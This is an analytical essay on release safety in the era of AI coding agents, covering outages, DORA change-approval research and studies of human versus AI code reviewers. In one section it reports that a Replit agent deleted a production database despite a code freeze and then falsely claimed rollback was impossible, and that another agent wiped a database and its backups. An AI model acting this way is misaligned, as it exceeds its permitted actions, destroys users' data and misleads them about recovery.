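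The July update was itself a fix. It had passed tests under heavy load and run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But Microsoft had tested mainly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, to see whether an update would overload them, and this fault did more harm on newer machines with more cores.

Microsoft realised it had a serious problem at 11:30 the next morning, about 15 hours after the traffic moved, and needed roughly another 15 hours to begin installing a repair. The Straits Times reports that rolling back recent updates had no effect because the fault was months old. *Microsoft’s outage started with a fix* quotes Jules Duvivier of the software company Upsun as saying there was "nothing to roll back" (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Engineers had to find the cause during the outage and write an update that returned the faulty part of Windows to its earlier behaviour.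 Servers that came back online immediately failed again under the waiting traffic.

The damage spread well beyond Microsoft. The Korea Times' *Microsoft 'deeply sorry' as outage triggers global chaos* (2026) reports problems in 74 countries and territories. Immigration New Zealand stopped processing visa applications. In Britain, a trade union said health service emergency call handlers could not pass on patients' details in the normal way.

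Microsoft said on 13 November that the incident was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, uses the outage to warn about unreviewed AI code but concedes that nobody can point to an outage in November that such code caused. The outage is therefore not evidence that agents write worse code than people, but it does show how little the labour of rewriting can matter. An agent might have helped to find the cause sooner, but writing code faster would have saved little of those 15 hours and none of the months in which the fault went unnoticed.

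It is weaker evidence for human review. Microsoft tries changes on small parts of its network before extending them, and the July fix passed those trials. A reviewer would have had to foresee a rare mix of heavy traffic, missing capacity and newer hardware. L was enormous, but d for this fault may have been close to zero, and tests on newer machines would probably have helped more than another reviewer.

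The outage also shows a weakness in Tane's plan to rely on monitoring and automatic rollback. If errors climb within minutes of a release, that release is probably the cause, and software can undo it. After four months, no release is the obvious cause, and other changes may depend on the faulty one. Microsoft's automatic systems reacted quickly in November, but they made the failure worse by moving traffic onto the remaining servers.

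Recovery is simpler when the mistake is fresh, but it can still be slow. In October 2025 a faulty configuration change brought down parts of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that engineers blocked further changes and at 17:40 UTC began to restore the last configuration known to work. They declared the outage over shortly after midnight. Safely restoring the old configuration across a worldwide network took more than six hours, even though they didn't have to write a new one.

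### When an agent deletes the data

Coding agents can also do damage without anyone releasing new code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs. He had declared a freeze on further code changes, but the agent deleted the records in the live production database.

It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin got the data back. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, but in posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit's rollback had worked after all. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollback as covering database changes.

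The best-known case of an agent deleting live data turned out to be reversible, but only because a copy of the data existed. An agent could perhaps have rebuilt the whole application in an afternoon, but it could not have worked out the contents of the missing records from the program's code.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating the development database from the live one, improved its rollback and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Customers can now restore a live database to an earlier point, but Replit's *Data recovery* lists only seven days of history on the Core plan. A deletion that a Core customer could have reversed on the second day may therefore be permanent if nobody notices it until the ninth.

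An agent can also delete backups. Woodruff describes one that in April 2026 deleted a startup's production database and all the backups of its storage volumes in nine seconds, with a single request. Backups give little protection against an agent that has permission to delete them.

Code review would not have prevented either deletion, because neither agent had proposed a change for anyone to read. Lemkin's code freeze did not help because it was only an instruction that the agent could still disobey. A more useful checkpoint would have blocked the command in the database until a person confirmed that the live records should be deleted.

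Such a check can pay for itself even if mistakes are extremely rare. Suppose a wrongful deletion would cost a company $500,000, a human reviewer would catch half of these errors, and each review costs $2. If only one request in 100,000 is a mistake, each review still prevents $2.50 in losses on average.

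## Change approval boards and staged release in DevOps research

Companies can mean two things by a "staged" release process. Some require a change to get permission from several groups, often including a board from outside the team, while others release the change to more and more users over time. Researchers have found little benefit in approval from outside the team, but releasing to a few users first reduces the damage a mistake does before anyone discovers it. Engineers who want fewer gates may object to both practices because both slow a release down.

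### Permission from outside the team

Most of the evidence on approval boards comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA). In DevOps, the people who write software work closely with the people who run it, and they automate as much of the release process as possible. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim built the research around a yearly survey, and Google has owned the programme since 2018.

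Their 2018 book *Accelerate* draws on four years of surveys, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. Respondents reported how often their team released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how quickly the team recovered from failures, and what share of its changes failed. They also chose between four descriptions of how their team approved changes:

- An outside body, such as a manager or board, approved every change.
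- An outside body approved only high-risk changes.
- Colleagues reviewed each other's changes.
- Nobody had to approve anything.

Outside approval was correlated with slower delivery, fewer releases and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the researchers' conclusion that outside approval "simply doesn't work" as a way to make systems more stable. The researchers also called it "worse than having no change approval process at all", a line repeated in High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023). Requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not correlated with delivery performance.

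The 2019 State of DevOps report, with about a thousand new respondents, found much the same. People whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the group with the worst delivery performance. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that the researchers again found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failures. They did find support for the idea that slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in large bundles, which are riskier.

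DORA also suggests that board members are often too far from the work to understand what a change will do. A board reviewing the online shop's new address page probably wouldn't know that last year's invoices refer to the old addresses. It would be unlikely to catch that mistake, and every change would have to wait for its next meeting.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, studied about a million changes at financial firms. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes in 2019. Kosli, which sells software for recording changes, calls such boards "risk theatre", but a high approval rate alone is weak evidence for that. Programmers may prepare more carefully when they know a board will read their plans, and peer code reviewers also approve most of what they see.

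A board also cannot stop a change that nobody submits to it. Staff at Swedbank changed an important IT system without following the bank's approval procedure. Sweden's regulator found that none of the bank's controls had caught this, according to High Scalability.

The DORA surveys show correlations, so they can't rule out that boards prevent some failures. A company with fragile systems has more reason to set up a board, and DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after a run of failures. If boards lowered these companies' failure rates to about the same level as everyone else's, a survey would show no correlation. The finding about speed is harder to explain away, because waiting for a meeting takes time.

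DORA recommends that a colleague on the team review each change before it joins the main code, and that automated tests and monitoring catch as many problems as possible. It also recommends that teams look for ways to flag risky changes early so that people can examine them more closely. Many regulations require someone other than the author to approve a change, and DORA says a colleague's recorded approval can meet that requirement. Boards would help teams coordinate, improve the process, and settle business questions, such as whether an early launch is worth the risk, instead of judging individual changes. Teams that understood how to get a change approved performed better, so even a company that keeps its board can benefit from explaining the procedure clearly.

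This research supports dropping some checkpoints, but it predates coding agents and doesn't depend on rewriting being easy. Approval boards already seemed not worth keeping when rework took weeks. An engineer who cites coding agents as the reason to abolish one reaches a sensible conclusion, but the research already supported it in 2018.

In *Accelerate*, teams that relied on code review within the team and teams with no approval process both did better than teams that needed outside approval. The book recommends code review, but this comparison does not show that it works better than no review.

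### Releasing to a few users first

The second kind of staging works even if nobody has judged the change correctly. Suppose the shop takes 100,000 orders an hour, and 1% of them normally fail because of expired cards and similar problems. A new version has a fault that raises the failure rate to 5%. The team needs to see about 20 extra failures to be confident that something is wrong, and then takes 30 minutes to decide what to do and roll back the change.

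| | Everyone gets the new version | 1% of customers get it first |
|---|---|---|
| Extra failed orders per hour | 4,000 | 40 |
| Time until 20 extra failures | 18 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Time to decide and roll back | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total extra failed orders | 2,020 | 40 |

The fault takes much longer to show up in the small group, but staged release still prevents 98% of the damage because few orders fail while people work out what to do. If software automatically rolled back the new version within one minute of the alarm, the totals would drop to about 87 and 21.

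A team with automatic rollback can remove people from this step and keep most of the protection, at least against faults its alarms can detect. Tane's proposal to let software manage releases is reasonable in this respect.

Orders stop failing once the rollback is complete, whether the programmer needs two days to write a corrected version or an agent needs ten minutes. The agent's speed gets customers the new address page sooner, but it doesn't help the 40 whose orders have already failed.

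A board that slows releases can weaken this protection, because rollback works best on small changes. If the board meets once a month and approves 50 changes for release together, each with a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, the bundle has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. Releasing the changes separately would let engineers undo a faulty one and leave the other 49 in place, though it would not reduce the number of faults.

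Staged release can miss faults, however. If a fault affects one order in 100,000, releasing the change to 1% of customers for an hour covers only 1,000 orders and has about a 1% chance of revealing it. A quiet fault, like the one that erased old addresses, may not set off an alarm at any stage. The team also has to wait at each stage, which prolongs the danger when the change fixes a security hole that attackers are already using.

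### CrowdStrike's update to every machine

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty file that crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. The company explained the failure that August in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks, so a fault in it can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent small data files describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour to all customers at once, since a description of a new attack is most useful before the attack spreads.

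The file CrowdStrike released on 19 July contained a rule that used 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had sent out similar rules since March without trouble because none of them used the twenty-first value. An automatic check had passed the file because its designers had also expected the program to supply 21 values.

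CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers. Many of them crashed on every restart before they could receive the correction, so technicians had to remove the file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

The correction was quick and needed no new code, but it mainly helped computers that had not yet loaded the file. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited a few minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If it had tested the file on its own computers first, perhaps no customer would have noticed.

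CrowdStrike's remedies included releasing these data files in stages and giving customers more control over when they received them. The company also added tests and made the program check how many values it had before reading one.

An approval board would probably have let the file through, because its members would have read that it had passed an automatic check and that similar rules had worked for months. A programmer comparing the rule with the program's code might have noticed the missing value, but a short trial on real computers would have revealed the fault even if no one had thought to look for it.

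This fault was ideal for staged release to catch, because it appeared almost immediately on any computer with an affected version of Falcon. Microsoft's July 2026 fix passed its early stages and failed only months later, under a rare combination of conditions. A team can't know in advance which kind of fault it has, so staged release works best alongside other checks.

### What DORA found about AI

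DORA measures software delivery in two ways. Throughput is how quickly changes move through the process. Delivery instability is how often releases fail or need unplanned fixes. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) divides these into five measures:

| Measure | Part of | Respondents' answers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from finished code to running product | Throughput | 24% took less than a day |
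| How often the organisation releases | Throughput | 23% released about once a day or more often |
| Time to recover from a failed release | Throughput | 57% took less than a day |
| Share of changes that fail and need repair | Instability | 38% put it above 16% |
| Share of releases that are unplanned fixes | Instability | 47% put it above 16% |

DORA calls the last of these the rework rate, but it counts releases, not the labour of redoing work. DORA groups recovery time under throughput, so a team that breaks its product every week and repairs it within minutes would have high instability but could still have high throughput. High instability alone doesn't show how long users had to put up with the failures.

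From its 2024 survey, DORA estimated that throughput fell by 1.5% and instability rose by 7.2% for every 25% increase in AI adoption. The researchers suspected that people were submitting larger changes because AI made it easier to write a lot of code. DORA had long associated larger changes with slower and less reliable releases.

In 2025 DORA replaced "DevOps" in the title of its yearly report with "AI-assisted Software Development" (RedMonk, 2025). Nearly 5,000 people answered the new survey between 13 June and 21 July. This time heavier users of AI reported higher throughput than similar people who used it less. They also reported better code and products, but still more delivery instability.

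The sizes of the 2024 and 2025 effects are not comparable. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA at Google Cloud, told TechTarget that the 2025 figures were in standard deviations, which measure a difference relative to the usual spread of answers. He described the improvements as real but not huge. The increase in instability was the second-largest of the ten effects DORA studied, after the increase in people's own effectiveness.

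These results call for caution because respondents estimated their own failure rates, and people can badly misjudge what AI does to their work. DORA cites a trial by the research organisation METR in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, though the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. Respondents who enjoy using AI may also rate code quality more favourably. That bias would not easily explain why the same people reported more failed releases, so the instability result is a little more convincing than the favourable ones.

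The survey also questioned each person only once. A team under pressure might use more AI and release more carelessly, even if neither caused the other. DORA tried to compare people with similar traits, workplaces and processes, but it could only adjust for differences it had measured.

DORA's measure of AI adoption is also only loosely related to the use of coding agents. It combined how much people relied on AI, how far they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem, but it did not include how much of a team's code AI had written. Although 90% of respondents used AI at work, 61% never used it as an agent that could make changes without direct oversight. Most respondents were describing their use of chatbots and code suggestions, whereas a team like OpenAI's merges changes nobody has read.

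DORA's newer report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), helps companies estimate whether AI tools are worth their cost. It has no new measurement of instability and relies on the 2025 survey instead. It describes the rise in instability as temporary, part of an early dip while people learn new habits and their tests and approval procedures catch up with the amount of code. It recommends small releases and better engineering tools to get through this period.

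The link between AI and throughput went from negative to positive in a single year, presumably as people and tools improved. Instability might fade in the same way, but it was higher among heavy AI users in both years, and nobody has yet shown that it goes away. DORA's own survey won't settle this soon. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA announced it would run no annual survey in 2026, while *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026) describes this as a decision to stop running it altogether.

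Coding agents have become common since the last survey, so its results may be too negative or too positive for late 2026. A more recent source is *AI in engineering* from DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work. DX found in the second quarter of 2026 that AI wrote more than half of merged code, and it raised concerns about pull request size and failure rates.

### Whether quick repairs make failures harmless

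Lopopolo thinks corrections take little effort and waiting wastes valuable time, and accepts that more mistakes will get through as a result. DORA's instability finding is consistent with this view. If agents repair failures fast enough, a team might reasonably accept more of them in return for faster work.

DORA tested this argument in 2025. In earlier surveys, people on teams with high instability had reported worse products and more burnout. If AI lets teams repair failures before they do much harm, this connection should be weaker among heavy AI users. The researchers "found no evidence" that it was. Instability went with worse products and more burnout however much AI people used.

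This counts against the idea that AI had already made failures harmless by mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about what agents could do, because most respondents never used them and the test compared respondents by how much they used AI, not by how quickly they repaired failures. A better test would compare teams that fail equally often but recover at different speeds. The general pattern also had exceptions, since DORA put 7% of respondents in a group with high instability and strong products.

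A worked example in DORA's 2026 report can be used to calculate how much faster repair would have to be. DORA imagines a company that releases software 50 times a year. 5% of releases fail, each failure takes four hours to repair, and each hour of downtime costs $100,000. After adopting AI, the company makes 56 releases a year and 6% of them fail. These numbers are all assumptions that readers can change.

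| | Failures a year | Hours per repair | Cost of downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.5 | 4 | $1,000,000 |
| With AI, same repair time | 3.36 | 4 | $1,344,000 |
| With AI, repairs in 3 hours | 3.36 | 3 | $1,008,000 |
| With AI, repairs in 1 hour | 3.36 | 1 | $336,000 |

If repairs take as long as before, the extra failures cost the company $344,000 a year. It would roughly break even if agents cut the repair time to three hours, and would be far better off if they cut it to one. Advocates of fast correction are right that a higher failure rate can be worth accepting, but only if the damage grows steadily with time and stops when the service comes back. This reasoning would not apply to CrowdStrike's customers, whose computers stayed broken after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file, or to other harm that a rollback cannot undo.

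In DORA's most recent survey on recovery times, only 21% of respondents said they generally restored service within an hour, and 43% needed a day or more, even though nearly all of them worked with AI. Writing the repair is only one part of recovery, and companies can speed up the other parts separately. Spotify more than doubled the number of changes it merged each month with the help of AI, and responded by changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity (InfoQ, *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development*, 2026).

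## Finding defects: human and AI reviewers

Whether a human review is worthwhile depends partly on the share of serious mistakes the reviewer catches. The 40% in the online shop example was only an illustration. If real reviewers catch far fewer, a team that stops human review loses little protection, even where a mistake would be very expensive. The team also loses little if an AI reviewer would have caught the same mistakes.

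### What people find when they review code

Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) compared what Microsoft's programmers wanted from code review with what they got. The researchers watched 17 people review code, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing, ranked first by 44% of the programmers. But only 78 of the comments, or 14%, were about defects. About twice as many suggested improvements, such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines.

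Most of the defect comments concerned small logic errors, such as a wrong condition or an unusual case the author had forgotten. Only five were about security. The sample came from discussions with at least two comments, so it leaves out comments that nobody answered.

Bacchelli and Bird think the main obstacle to finding defects is understanding the change. Programmers told them that finding defects took more understanding than any other purpose of review. A reviewer who doesn't know the code can still comment on its formatting, and one senior developer had seen reviewers do this "while missing the fact that there were security issues".

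Two years later, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported similar proportions, also from Microsoft. About 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. The code's author found 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was reviewing that part of the program for the first time, and 67% by the third time. Comments became less useful when a change touched 20 or more files, which an agent can easily do in one pull request.

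The paper's title claims more than these numbers support. As Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out, the share of comments about defects differs from the share of defects that reviewers find. Suppose a reviewer leaves 20 comments on a change and three of them, or 15%, identify defects. The reviewer found every defect if the change contained three, but only a tenth of them if it contained 30.

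Researchers can get closer to an answer by looking at defects found after a release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, did this for four releases from three open-source projects: Qt, which programmers use to build applications, and the graphics and imaging tools VTK and ITK. They treated each folder of code as a component, then measured the share of its changes that received a review and counted the defects fixed in the six months after the release. They also controlled for other factors associated with defects, such as the component's size and its number of earlier defects.

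Components with less review tended to have more defects later, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0, the researchers' model predicted at least one later defect in a typical component if reviewers had looked at less than 60% of its changes, and at least two if they had looked at less than 6%. Poor-quality review was also associated with more defects. Among fully reviewed components in Qt 5.0, the model predicted five extra defects where at least 84% of the changes had been approved only by their own authors. Components with many undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases where the researchers could test this. A longer version, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), also linked later defects to reviewers' lack of expertise.

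The paper's counts for Qt can be used to compare the components directly:

| Release | Fully reviewed components with a later defect | Other components with a later defect |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |

The gap is small in Qt 5.0 and large in Qt 5.1. But when McIntosh and colleagues controlled for other differences between components, review coverage was significant in Qt 5.0 and not in Qt 5.1, so the result evidently depends a good deal on the method.

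Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, which repeated the analysis on the original Qt data and then on Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review varied between releases and with the other variables included. Models without review measures explained later defects equally well or better. A component's earlier defects, size and pattern of authorship were more reliable predictors. The team discussed this with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than these traditional ones.

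These studies can't show that review finds nothing, because they had very little unreviewed code for comparison. Programmers had reviewed more than 98% of the changes in Qt 5.0, and Chrome requires a review of every change. Reviewers may also take more care over risky code, which would hide some of their effect. The studies mostly compare thorough review with careless review, so they offer little evidence about what happens when a team stops reviewing altogether. They give some reason to think a team would lose little by dropping careless reviews from people who don't know the code, and more by dropping reviews from people who know it well. They don't provide a figure to replace the shop's 40%.

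### How often developers accept an AI reviewer's suggestions

Studies of AI reviewers have mostly measured what developers do with the comments. In the largest comparison with human reviewers, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, each about a particular block of changed code. Some comments included replacement code that the code's author could accept. Developers adopted 56.5% of these suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI. For suggestions about defects, the rates were 53.7% and 16.7%.

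The AI reviewers included CodeRabbit, GitHub Copilot, Gemini Code Assist, Cursor and Claude Code. GitHub's records don't show which version of a tool wrote each comment. The data ends in November 2025, so all the models behind these comments are at least a year old, and current models are considerably stronger.

Even for the older tools, the adoption rate is a poor guide to how many defects they caught, because that also depends on how many suggestions they made. In this data, AI reviewers made 33,019 suggestions about defects and people made 616. Developers adopted about 5,500 of the AI suggestions and about 330 of the human ones, so AI reviewers contributed nearly 17 times as many fixes despite their lower adoption rate. But this comparison undercounts the fixes that human reviewers prompted, because they often describe a problem in words and let the author work out the code. They supplied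 replacement code in 21% of their conversations, compared with 57% for AI.

A suggestion can be useful even if the developer never adopts it. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the final code moved closer to the suggested wording. They examined 383 AI suggestions that had received a reply but had not been adopted under this definition. In 24% of these cases, the developer had fixed the problem in another way, so the AI reviewer had presumably found something worth fixing even though its suggestion counted as a failure. Another 29% of the suggestions were wrong, and some of those would have broken the program.

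Developers sometimes turn down correct advice too. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments from September 2023 to September 2025 that had received a reply from a developer. Developers accepted 36% and rejected 56%, and the rest led to a discussion with colleagues. About a quarter of the comments were false alarms, and nearly as many were correct but unwanted. For example, CodeRabbit recommended handling errors in a new function, and the developer answered that the code was only a prototype.

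The sample covers only about 9% of the comments that CodeRabbit left on code in these projects, because developers didn't reply to the rest. They may have fixed the problems raised in some of those comments and left others unread. During the study, CodeRabbit changed its underlying models several times, the acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month, and the share of rejected comments that were invalid fell.

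Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, looked instead at how often projects merged agents' pull requests. The merge rate was 68% for the 1,176 pull requests that only people had commented on, and 45% for the 281 that only AI reviewers had commented on. The paper concludes that AI reviewers should assist people, not replace them.

That advice may be sound, but merge rates are weak support for it. A pull request that nobody on the project wants may attract no human comments and never be merged, whatever an AI reviewer writes. A reviewer who does a good job by finding a fatal flaw also lowers the merge rate. The paper names products, not models, and it counts security scanners as AI reviewers along with tools such as Copilot. GitHub's scanner had commented on 36 of the 98 abandoned pull requests that only AI reviewers had looked at.

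Newer AI reviewers can search the whole project and run tools, whereas earlier ones mostly commented on the changed lines. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), by the same group as the study of 278,790 conversations, compares these generations across 1.02 million pull requests from May 2022 to February 2026. In two of the three groups of projects, reviews became faster for their size after agents arrived. The paper has no count of defects, so it measures warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes or missing explanations. At least one warning sign appeared in 69% to 76% of pull requests with only human reviewers, compared with 78% to 94% of those with AI reviewers.

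Most of that difference came from one sign, which the researchers call "review buddies," where the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that runs a single AI reviewer on everything will show this sign automatically. This doesn't mean that the reviewer missed anything, but if it has a blind spot, that will affect nearly every change.

To measure directly how many defects reviewers catch, researchers need code whose defects they already know. They can then count the defects each reviewer finds and the false alarms each one raises. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes a small test of this kind with 30 pull requests. Some contained known violations of a project's rules, and five were clean. Two of Anthropic's cheaper models, Haiku and Sonnet, tried to repair the code, with or without a review by GitHub Copilot.

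Each model worked on the five clean pull requests three times after receiving Copilot's comments. In 12 of the 15 runs, it edited code that had nothing wrong with it. An adoption rate would count these edits in the reviewer's favour. This will become a bigger problem as agents answer more review comments, because an agent may accept a pointless suggestion that a busy programmer would ignore.

### When two reviewers miss the same mistakes

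Two reviewers have correlated errors if they tend to fail on the same cases. The second reviewer then adds little, however good it is on its own. What matters is how many of the first reviewer's misses it catches:

chance that both miss a mistake = chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses it when the first has

Suppose coding agents leave 100 serious mistakes in the shop's code. An AI reviewer catches 70 of them and misses 30. The shop is considering three ways to check the code again.

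| Second check | Mistakes it would catch working alone | Mistakes it catches among the remaining 30 | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same AI model again | 70 of 100 | 3 | 27 |
| A different AI model with unrelated errors | 70 of 100 | 21 | 9 |
| A person with unrelated errors | 40 of 100 | 12 | 18 |

In this example, the person is a much worse reviewer than the AI model, but having the person do the second check is still more useful than running the same model again. The best second check is another strong AI reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, if the shop can find one.

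The automatic check that passed CrowdStrike's faulty file in 2024 was based on the same wrong assumption as the file, so running it repeatedly would not have exposed the problem.

The same thing can happen when a model reviews its own code. An agent usually tests and rereads its work before opening a pull request, so the mistakes that remain are ones it has already failed to notice. Jain objects to AI reviewers on the grounds that a second agent has the first one's blind spots, and this objection is strongest when both agents are the same model.

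AI agents often review pull requests written by the same product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026 that had both an AI author and an AI reviewer. In 208,145 of them, or 84%, the same product did both jobs. Copilot wrote most of these. The researchers collected only the AI reviews, so people may also have reviewed some of the pull requests.

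These products weren't obviously lenient towards their own work. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on other agents'. Devin and Amazon Q also commented more on their own, while OpenAI's Codex commented about equally on both. But the pull requests may have differed in size and difficulty, and a reviewer can leave many comments and still miss a serious defect. The earlier study of 300 projects had a similar result. When AI reviewers commented on agents' code, which was nearly always their own, 31% of the conversations led to a related change, compared with 25% for code by people.

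Selvanayagam and Ghaleb say they could not assess shared blind spots because they didn't know which models the products used or which defects the code contained. One product can use several models, and two competing products can use the same one, so buying a reviewer from another company doesn't guarantee that a different model will review the code. They propose planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one.

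The test in *Fixed or Deleted?* hints at what such an experiment might find. On the faulty pull requests, Haiku and Sonnet did not repair the code significantly better with Copilot's review than alone. They did significantly better with feedback from a separate checker. The Copilot comparison included only 24 faulty pull requests, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit, and stronger models might make better use of a review. But the result fits the idea that a different kind of check adds more than another general opinion. StrongDM's team had a similar idea when it kept its test scenarios where the coding agent couldn't read them.

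Human reviewers also provide a different kind of check, because they know things that aren't in the code. In the study of 300 projects, over 95% of the AI comments either proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. When people reviewed other people's code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. The shop's reviewer found the problem with old invoices by asking such a question. An AI reviewer could also have found it, but only if it had looked at the invoice software or knew that the shop must keep its records.

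However, people's errors are not completely independent of AI's, since some code is hard for everyone. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Telling them that AI had written it made no clear difference.

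Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they demanded more evidence before approving AI-written code than human-written code. More of them also said they would run the code or work through the critical cases themselves. These habits should help people catch what an AI reviewer has missed, if they keep them up when busy.

None of these studies measured how many of an AI reviewer's misses a person would catch, but the shop can work out how many a person must catch to justify the cost of human review. Suppose again that one in twenty changes to the refund code contains a serious mistake, that each mistake costs about $50,000, and that a human review costs $60. A thousand changes contain 50 mistakes, and human review of all thousand changes costs $60,000. If an AI reviewer catches 70% of the mistakes first, 15 remain. Human review saves more than it costs if it catches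 at least two of those 15.

If the AI reviewer catches 95% of mistakes, two or three remain in every thousand changes, and human reviewers would have to catch about half of those to be worth their cost. If it catches 99%, one mistake remains in every two thousand changes, and even a perfect human reviewer would cost more than the defects they prevented.

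## Can human review keep up with AI-written code?

The shop's calculations are based on reviewers having time to read each change properly. Tane and Monperrus expect agents to produce code faster than people can read it, so that changes pile up awaiting review or reviewers rubber-stamp them. Rubber-stamping is worse than no review because it still delays the team and catches almost nothing.

Suppose the shop's reviewers can read 20 pull requests a day, and agents raise the number arriving from 18 to 24. The queue grows by four a day, so after 50 working days 200 changes are waiting, which is ten days' work. The shop can't let the queue keep growing, but it can avoid rubber-stamping if it has programmers write less and review more, proposes fewer changes, or stops requiring review for some of them.

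Reading speed does limit how much code people can review. Kamalı and colleagues cite studies suggesting that reviewers should cover no more than 200 lines an hour to keep finding defects. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI produced about a million lines in five months. At 200 lines an hour, three engineers who did nothing but read for 40 hours a week would have covered roughly half of them. The volume argument is correct for a team like that, but few companies have increased their output by nearly as much.

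### Longer reviews at 655 firms

The best evidence on ordinary companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. The paper uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The records cover code changes, reviews, tasks and meetings, and show when each firm began using AI coding tools.

Firms adopted agents at different times, partly because some took longer over security checks, legal approval and trials. Suppose one firm starts using agents in March and a similar one starts in September. Between those dates, the second firm indicates roughly what would have happened at the first without agents. Chen and Stratton compared hundreds of firms this way. The method works only if early and late adopters would otherwise have developed similarly, so it would mislead if firms tended to buy agents just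 as they started big projects.

The estimates have changed since the summer. Chen and Stratton released a new version on 14 November, which Woodruff (2026) summarises in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| After a firm adopted coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
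| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | No significant change, and at most +12% | +13.7%, of borderline significance |

A task counts as finished once its code is running in the product. The November estimate for finished tasks is higher than the largest increase the August version allowed for, so it may well change again. The stronger agents of summer 2026 and the different set of firms could each explain part of the change. Still, in both versions, finished tasks rose much less than code did. In August, Chen and Stratton also checked whether tasks had become bigger and found no sign that they had.

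In the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to getting approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited about 60% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took nearly 60% longer once started. Comments per change rose by 38.6%, and in the August version, a larger share of changes needed revision.

These figures imply a much longer queue. The average number of open pull requests equals the number arriving each day times the average number of days each stays open. A firm that received 20 a day and approved each after one day would have 20 open on average. If it now receives 27 a day and each stays open for 1.56 days, it would have about 42.

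But the typical firm moved people into review rather than rubber-stamping code. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Woodruff had written earlier that week that most teams end up rubber-stamping, but withdrew the claim after reading the new version.

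Review labour and lines of code both rose by about 44%, so reviewers were spending roughly as much time on each line as before. Much of the extra time to approval was presumably waiting. Woodruff's conclusion that reviewers are now reading harder therefore seems a little too strong, but they have kept up the old level of care as the code has grown, so they are far from giving up.

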